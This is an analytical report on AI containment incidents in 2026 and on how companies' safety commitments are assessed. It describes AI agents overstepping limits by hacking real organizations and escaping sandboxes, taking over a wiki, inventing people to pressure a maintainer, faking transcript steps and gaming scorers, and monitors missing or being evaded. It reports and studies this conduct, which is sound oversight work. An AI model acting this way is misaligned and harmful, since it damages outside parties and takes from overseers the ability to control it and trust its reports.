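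OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would be a large improvement on finding out eight days afterwards, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what the attack looked like. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so some of those environments stayed in use longer.

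### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target. A setup error at Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments, had left them connected to the internet, and Claude broke into real organizations instead.

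The three incidents took place in six runs, four of which involved attacks on the same company. Two of the three affected organizations did not know they had been affected until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30.

Dividing the affected runs by all the runs gives

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.0000426, or about 4.3 per 100,000

The figure has several problems as a measure of how often Claude attacks outsiders. Only runs with an open connection count as exposure. If 600 of the runs had one, the rate among them would be 1%, more than 200 times as high. The four runs against one company also repeated a single failure, because the fictional target in that exercise happened to share its name with a real business. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the original figure to 2.1 per 100,000.

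The runs also differed in how strongly they tempted an agent to look for a way out. OpenAI has the best data on this. None of its models has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its ExploitGym tests, and some of those tasks may be impossible. This 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

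(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A company could probably prevent many containment failures by removing impossible tasks from its tests. That is worth doing, but the lower count would not mean its models had become more careful.

### The incident that the first search missed

The July count was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Reuters reported the missed case in *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, published by KSL.

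The first search had therefore found at most three of four incidents, or 75%. The run it missed was not among the 141,006 transcripts searched, so even a perfect reading of them would not have found it. Listing every place where something could have gone wrong was as important as reading the transcripts carefully.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Seven affected runs in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1.5 per 100 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had found only one more failure while adding an enormous number of transcripts in which a failure was much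 less likely, not because the models had become safer in those weeks.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find. Finding "no others as severe" doesn't rule out milder cases, which would be useful as near misses.

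Another reason for caution about letting Claude do the reading comes from Anthropic's test of new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the most serious incident. In that transcript, the model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behavior.

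Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A company that reviewed a tenth of its transcripts and never misread one would have a 10% chance of catching an incident confined to one run, and a 34% chance of catching one spread over four runs (1 − 0.9⁴). Three of Anthropic's four incidents were each confined to one run.

### The UK institute's own tests

In July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking test took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

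AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape containment but used permitted access to do things nobody had authorized. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* argues for separating such cases from OpenAI's, where agents broke through a barrier, and Anthropic's, where someone had left access open. That seems right for anyone tracking a trend, because each kind of failure has a different remedy. Incidents at different companies can also share a cause. Irregular ran the environments behind Anthropic's first three incidents, a similar one at Meta and a separate one involving OpenAI's models, so counting them separately would overstate the number of independent failures.

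AISI's data have a clearer denominator than Anthropic's, because every agent had internet access:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Across all 122 runs the share is 8.2%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's July figure, even though Claude Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents. The 21% is still an unreliable estimate of how that model behaves. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task legitimately. For the five other models, the true rate could be as high as about 7% by the rule of three.

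AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had. The first unauthorized action was on July 25, and a security alert about unusual network traffic came on July 28. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Stopping 122 runs was easier than stopping the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. AISI also concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

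| Incident | Began | Tester noticed | Delay | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days | August 4 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19 | 8 days | July 21 |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | July 24 | At least 12 weeks | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | At least 6 months | September 9 |

Anthropic looks worst here partly because it searched its old records. Undiscovered incidents don't count toward a company's average time to detection, so a company that notices only the most obvious failures can have an excellent average. Each old case found in a search makes the average worse. Time to detection is therefore a fair way to compare companies only if they have searched equally far back.

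### A setup error or a flaw in the model

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been misinformed about the internet connection, and Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped once it realized its target was real.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about much of this. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and given it clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also restarted the model that had stopped by itself, and it continued the attack in most of the new attempts, so the good news from July may have been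 luck.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the setup error and to two flaws in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly sealed. That is consistent with blaming the models too, because the open connection let Claude reach real companies and the flaws help explain why it attacked them.

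A count of containment failures mixes the two causes. To isolate the model's contribution, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is probably the best evidence of improvement from these incidents, but it is hard to know how strong it is, because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's earlier pre-release tests had given no warning of behavior this severe.

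### What outside investigators concluded

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (another AI safety non-profit), study the Hugging Face breach on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that found the message board, about 700 of which went on to join the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% soon joined in. The agents' written reasoning showed they knew that joining was out of bounds and unethical. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

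This makes it difficult to treat the breach as purely a security lapse. OpenAI calls the behavior misaligned, though it also describes the circumstances as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, contained faked steps, in which the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and they could not rule out subtler ones. These fakes were meant to deceive the scorer, not human reviewers, but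 a faked log can mislead either. If agents get better at faking logs, a company's search of its own records will find fewer incidents even if just as many occur.

The investigation leaves most of the delays in OpenAI's timeline unconfirmed. It focused on July 7 to 13, and its agreed scope excluded how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

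Anthropic signed an agreement in September for METR to review its own incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. The agreement's first term is eight weeks. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident.

### Do tests without safeguards count?

All the agents in these hacking tests ran without some of the protections that customers' versions have. An OpenAI spokesperson said the conditions in the AISI incident "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Evidence from both OpenAI and Anthropic supports this. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its Codex coding product cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the level in its research tests. Anthropic found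 that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely.

So the incidents are much better evidence of whether companies can control their models before release than of how often customers' agents attack strangers. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and product safeguards don't help with such a model. The trouble had also started earlier, outside hacking tests. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet during training tried to break through the barrier blocking its internet access because its task depended on files it could not open.

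### When looking harder makes a company look worse

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic had no public record of such incidents, and by September it had four. Nearly all of that increase came from searching its records. A developer with just as many intrusions in its logs would still have reported none if it hadn't looked, so finding none after a search deserves more credit than having none to report without one. For example, METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations in August and reported no evidence so far that agents had hacked anyone, but made clear that this was only an initial scan.

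OpenAI's record shows how much outsiders depend on a company's willingness to publish. Starting in May, its agents took over a German wiki for programmers and used it to trade tips on cheating and getting around restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

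Outside researchers found the edits in late August while looking for signs of stray agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had already known for weeks. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published its story on September 4, and did not say when it had learned of it. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how long OpenAI knew about the episode before disclosing it.

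OpenAI took only two days to disclose the Hugging Face breach, but the victim had already gone public and knew of evidence pointing to OpenAI. Nobody had publicly reported the wiki episode when OpenAI learned of it. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but how quickly a company discloses incidents that others already know about may be a poor guide to how it handles the rest.

Sources also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to widen the investigation but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged the investigation, and it has promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wants to make independent audits mandatory.

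Companies could make their searches comparable by planting fake intrusions in their logs and publishing how many they found. Suppose one company finds four real incidents and 18 of 20 planted ones. Its search catches about 90%, which suggests that it had four or five real incidents in total. Another company finds one real incident but only two of its 20 planted ones. Its search catches about 10%, so it probably had closer to ten real incidents, more than the first company even though it reported fewer.

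## Outside assessments with inside access

A company that searches its own records still decides what the public hears about them. In early 2026, before that summer's escapes, four companies gave METR inside access to judge what their AI agents could get away with. Other researchers have tried to estimate the size of harms that nobody has seen yet by combining test results with expert judgment.

### Means, motive and opportunity

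METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without any human's knowledge or permission.

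METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. According to the *Progress Report*, the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

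The main evidence comes from METR's summary and from 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a video by a non-profit that gives career advice.

| | Reasons for concern | Reasons for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 to 20 hours | Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling 16 good strategies for evading monitors from 16 bad ones |
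| Motive | Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one very hard programming task | METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | A METR researcher working inside Anthropic got past its monitors with modest effort | Monitors with access to his notes would have caught him almost immediately |

An agent could start an unauthorized deployment for a mundane reason, without any larger plan. Training rewards agents for appearing to finish their tasks, and extra computing power helps them do that. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which the account that Opus 4.6 was supposed to use had run out of credit. The model acknowledged its instructions, noted that the scorer checked only the output, and used a free model it found online instead.

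The strategy test is reassuring but small. A model that guessed would get at least 21 of the 32 answers right about 6% of the time, so a later model would have to score much higher than 21 before anyone could be confident it had improved.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The summer's escapes partly fit its assessment, since OpenAI's agents spent weeks reaching systems they were not supposed to use but could not continue once staff stopped the tests. However, OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense.

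### Forty-four incidents and who reported them

As part of the same project, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has so far listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Shared anonymously by companies in the pilot | 2 |

Anthropic's published documents supplied 21 incidents, seven times as many as OpenAI's, and Google's and Meta's supplied none. This is more likely because Anthropic writes more down than because its agents behave worse. Thirteen of the 21 come from what it published about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR included every public incident that was described in enough detail, so a company could stay out of the catalog by describing its incidents vaguely. If Anthropic had published no incidents, the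 catalog would have shrunk to 23, even though the agents would have behaved no differently.

METR's own 18 cases don't give a rate either, because METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting ones after a quick review.

The severity grades are more useful than the incident count. METR grades each incident separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). For example, breaking out of a test environment is overreach, and lying to the user about it is deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating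 it or trying to shut it down.

An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself, which is a possible source of bias, though the grader affects only the position within a tier.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This holds for the 44 incidents, but the catalog would not include any that an agent had hidden well. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose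 not to report.

### What the companies could hold back

METR discloses the pilot's weaknesses. A company could leave at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced its departure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

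METR also needs companies to keep cooperating with it. It admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons makes the pilot less useful for judging commitments. The four companies have made different promises, so comparing them might have given some idea of whether stricter promises go with better monitoring.

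Still, none of the four could veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were still working under older terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which let Anthropic block publication or redact anything it liked, though it did neither.

### What happened in late 2026

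METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but had not published a second four-company report by early December. Its main assessment that fall instead examined how much AI was speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. The speed of AI research is a leading indicator of loss-of-control risk because faster progress leaves less time to fix a problem before a more capable model arrives.

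METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the assessment team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

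In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. However, it considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubt that a scorecard based on public documents could not have raised.

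Readers can't settle the disagreement, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues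 that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

One of the four, the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's paper, stresses that Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right would have been useful in METR's pilot, where it was possible to withdraw without saying so publicly.

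### What a comparison over time would need

A second report like METR's pilot might conclude that agents could now start larger rogue deployments. That alone would not show that the companies' commitments had failed, because the agents' means of doing so depend mostly on how capable the models are, while their opportunity depends mostly on the safeguards.

Assessors could separate the two by keeping the old agents and the old monitors and testing every combination. Suppose they give each agent 100 chances to sabotage a practice project and record how often the monitors catch it:

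| Share of attempts caught | Spring monitors | Fall monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Spring agent | 40% | 80% |
| Fall agent | 15% | 45% |

The new monitors caught 45% of the new agent's attempts, three times the 15% that the old monitors would have caught. Someone who compared only spring with fall would see a rise from 40% to 45% and conclude that little had changed. The 15% is a counterfactual, which most other indicators lack. However, it covers only the monitors, and someone would still have to show that the company built them because of its commitment.

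The assessors would also need to assess the same companies each time, or at least have a public record of which had left. If the company with the weakest monitoring dropped out before the second round, the average would improve even if no company had changed anything. They would need to define terms such as "small" and "highly robust" so that another team could apply them. They would also need to report what they asked to see and did not get, because otherwise better access could make a company look worse, just as searching more records does. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said repeatable tests matter alongside access.

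Evaluators disagree about what to repeat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. That would suit comparisons over time, because a claim such as "our monitors catch 90% of sabotage attempts" can be retested every six months. Cotra, who helped lead METR's pilot, thinks companies' current claims are too vague to verify and don't cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders investigate broadly and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. She is probably right about companies' current claims. But if evaluators investigate different questions each time, their results won't show a trend, so they would need to keep at least a few tests the same.

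### From test scores to expected damage

METR judged a rogue deployment plausible but did not give a probability or estimate how much harm one would do. Quantitative risk models are meant to supply such figures. Modelers break a harm into steps, estimate each one, and combine the results, much as nuclear regulators do with near misses. The resulting estimate is attractive as an indicator for catastrophes because it can change before any harm occurs.

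Researchers at SaferAI and other organizations built nine such models for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage from each kind of attack as

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One scenario is a ransomware attack on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The researchers first use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking tactics, to choose the steps an attacker has to complete. They then use crime data, past cases and expert review to estimate the damage without AI. The numbers below are made up, and the list of steps is shorter than a real one.

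| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of breaking in | 25% | 35% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of locking the files | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 10% | 16.8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $100 million | $363 million |

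The right-hand column depends on how capable the AI is, which Murray and colleagues measure with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers use the hardest task an AI can solve as a measure of its ability, and experts estimate each number in the column for attackers who have that AI. An expert might say that the chance of breaking in rises from 25% to 35% if the AI can solve a certain exercise, and give a range around the 35%.

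A computer then draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. One draw might have 110 groups making 35 attempts each, with a 12% chance of success and $400,000 in damage per success, for a total of about $185 million. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the same procedure for other AI risks.

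Based on the models, the AI systems of the time appeared to raise the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. These results are already dated because the best Cybench score the researchers mention is 60%, for Claude 4.5.

### Where a safeguard enters

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. They therefore estimate the risk with no working safeguards. To judge a commitment, an assessor also has to account for the share of attackers whom the safeguards stop.

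In the example, AI adds $263 million to the yearly damage. Suppose 40% of the attackers get past the safeguards, and the other 60% carry on as they would have without AI. The expected damage is then

$100 million + 0.4 × $263 million ≈ $205 million

The safeguards appear to prevent about $158 million in damage a year. But some of the blocked attackers will switch to another company's model. If half of them find one that is equally good and unprotected, 70% of the attackers end up with AI help:

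$100 million + (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) × $263 million ≈ $284 million

Displacement has cut the benefit in half, to about $79 million. The calculation is simple, but nobody has good data for either the 40% figure or the halving.

In this calculation, the most important missing fact is how easily blocked attackers can switch. If a company spent a year reducing the 40% to 20%, but blocked attackers could still switch as easily as before, the expected damage would fall only from $284 million to about $258 million.

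### How far the experts disagreed

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their differences, and then answer again. Murray and colleagues found that the experts differed greatly in how confident they were. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about chances of success, which can't go above 100%. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable models.

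Such disagreements compound when the model multiplies the factors. Suppose the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage could each be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the total could typically be wrong by a factor of about 6.7 (3 to the power of √3), which would turn $363 million into a range from $54 million to $2.4 billion. If someone who overestimates one quantity tends to overestimate them all, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27.

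Comparisons from a model of this kind are more reliable than its estimates of total damage. In the displacement example, the safeguards remove 30% of the damage that AI adds, whether that damage is $263 million or ten times as much. The model is therefore more useful for choosing between two safeguards than for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. The models' estimates of the chances of success were close to the humans', but their estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities were lower, which lowered their estimates of total risk. The models' estimates were also less uncertain, especially for very capable AI, but that doesn't make them more trustworthy, since nobody yet knows which group's estimates are more accurate.

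### Checking an estimate before the catastrophe

Some parts of the model can be checked now. Researchers could test the chance of breaking in by having skilled hackers attack a practice network, half with the AI and half without. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, they would need about 330 attempts in each group to distinguish a 35% success rate from a 25% one. Researchers can also compare forecasts about common crimes with what happens. If experts give 90% ranges for 20 figures that insurers or police will publish next year, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true figure. If only ten do, the experts are overconfident, and analysts could widen their ranges for rarer attacks too.

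No experiment can show how many more people will decide to become attackers, or how much damage they will do. These are also among the quantities the experts disagreed on most.

Anthropic's staff surveys show how easily such estimates go wrong. Its February 2026 risk report used an employee survey to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that the survey provided little support for it. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In informal polls that October, staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR thought the company's models were then improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because an employee can finish her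 own work sooner and still have to wait for a training run. Using the staff figure as the rate of progress in a risk model would therefore greatly overstate that rate.

### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Murray and colleagues argue that if-then commitments never measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. People have to state their assumptions when they estimate a risk numerically. Two experts who call a risk "moderate" may mean very different things, but if one expects 120 criminal groups and the other 500, they can see where they disagree. Regulators could also set limits on expected harm, as they do in some older industries.

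The main objection is that a dollar figure looks like a measurement even when most of it is guesswork. A board that reads "$284 million" may forget the range around it, and a company that wants a lower figure can choose more optimistic experts. The researchers share some of this concern and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. Their models also count only economic damage, and they use hacking benchmarks even for steps such as tricking employees, which those benchmarks don't test.

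Harms that nobody has seen pose a further problem. Murray and colleagues favored scenarios based on attacks that were already common and dropped those they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking power plants. That makes sense for a first attempt, because common attacks provide data for the baseline. But frontier commitments are largely about attacks that have never happened, including ones that AI might make realistic for the first time. Because the harms are heavy-tailed, a single omitted scenario could outweigh all nine that were included.

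Publishing the numbers seems better than keeping them vague, as long as the ranges and assumptions are included. A company could use the risk model to decide which safeguard to build next, and outsiders could see which assumption the company's case depends on. It would be a mistake to approve an AI model because its expected damage came out just below a limit. If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of seven, even a result at a fifth of the limit would not show that the true figure was below it.

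## Whether AI commitments have changed decisions and results

A commitment can lower risk only if the company that made it acts differently as a result. To judge whether a commitment changed a particular decision, evaluators need to know what the written policy required and what else could explain the choice. They can also compare companies to see whether those that promised more get better results.

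### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was too deceptive and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done.

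OpenAI's written policy did not clearly require this decision. The release thresholds in its 2025 Preparedness Framework depend on what a model can do, and the framework sets no maximum rate of deception. The nearest rule requires that the case for safeguards on a model with High or Critical abilities hold up against any tendency the model has to undermine them. OpenAI could have released a deceptive model under that rule by building stronger safeguards around it. However, the company had been rewriting the framework since August, so a stricter internal rule may have applied by late September. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which lists alignment tests among the steps for using a model inside the company. The decision and the policy may have influenced each other.

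Commercial motives could partly explain the cancellation. Customers don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did, so the model was arguably a bad product as well as a risky one. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Earlier that month it had closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers because of heavy use of Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But a shortage explains a delay better than a cancellation, since OpenAI could have replaced the older Astra with the new one.

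The timing was also convenient, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which makes a publicity motive seem less likely.

In June, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the September decision as seemingly unilateral and credits OpenAI for it, but argues that a private company should not be making such decisions.

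OpenAI's slowdown in August has a stronger link to a written promise. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, at which the framework requires a halt to development. The breach might have caused a pause even without the framework. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by September 11, so the pause did not delay it for long.

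The harm that the September decision prevented is hard to estimate. Customers kept using the older Astra, so the benefit is the difference between its failure rate and the shelved model's, multiplied by the amount of use. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, which is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the problem. A score for GPT-6.1 on the same test would show how much had changed, and OpenAI could still let Gray Swan test the shelved model.

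### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software without human direction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026), the model broke out of an isolated environment during a test, emailed a researcher to announce its escape, and posted on public channels without being told to. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave access to approved partners, twelve of which it named at launch, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems.

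By then Anthropic was working under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which two months earlier had dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its hacking ability and, according to The Next Web, did not cite a threshold in the policy. The restriction looks more like a judgment about one model than compliance with a rule.

Anthropic stood to benefit commercially from the program, which brought its best model to large institutions with up to $100 million in usage credits as an incentive. The announcement also advertised how powerful the model was. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also held back GPT-2 in 2019 over dangers that turned out to be overstated, and many people now see that episode as a communications exercise. Fear of lawsuits after a major hack would also have been a reason for caution. Still, a company interested only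 in revenue would probably have sold access to many more customers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that other developers would eventually build models this powerful, so the restriction could only give the partners more time to fix flaws. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests that this time would run out between August and November 2026. The restriction's value depends on how many serious flaws the partners fixed before then. They presumably recorded when they fixed each one, and a published count by severity would be a good outcome indicator for this decision.

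### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

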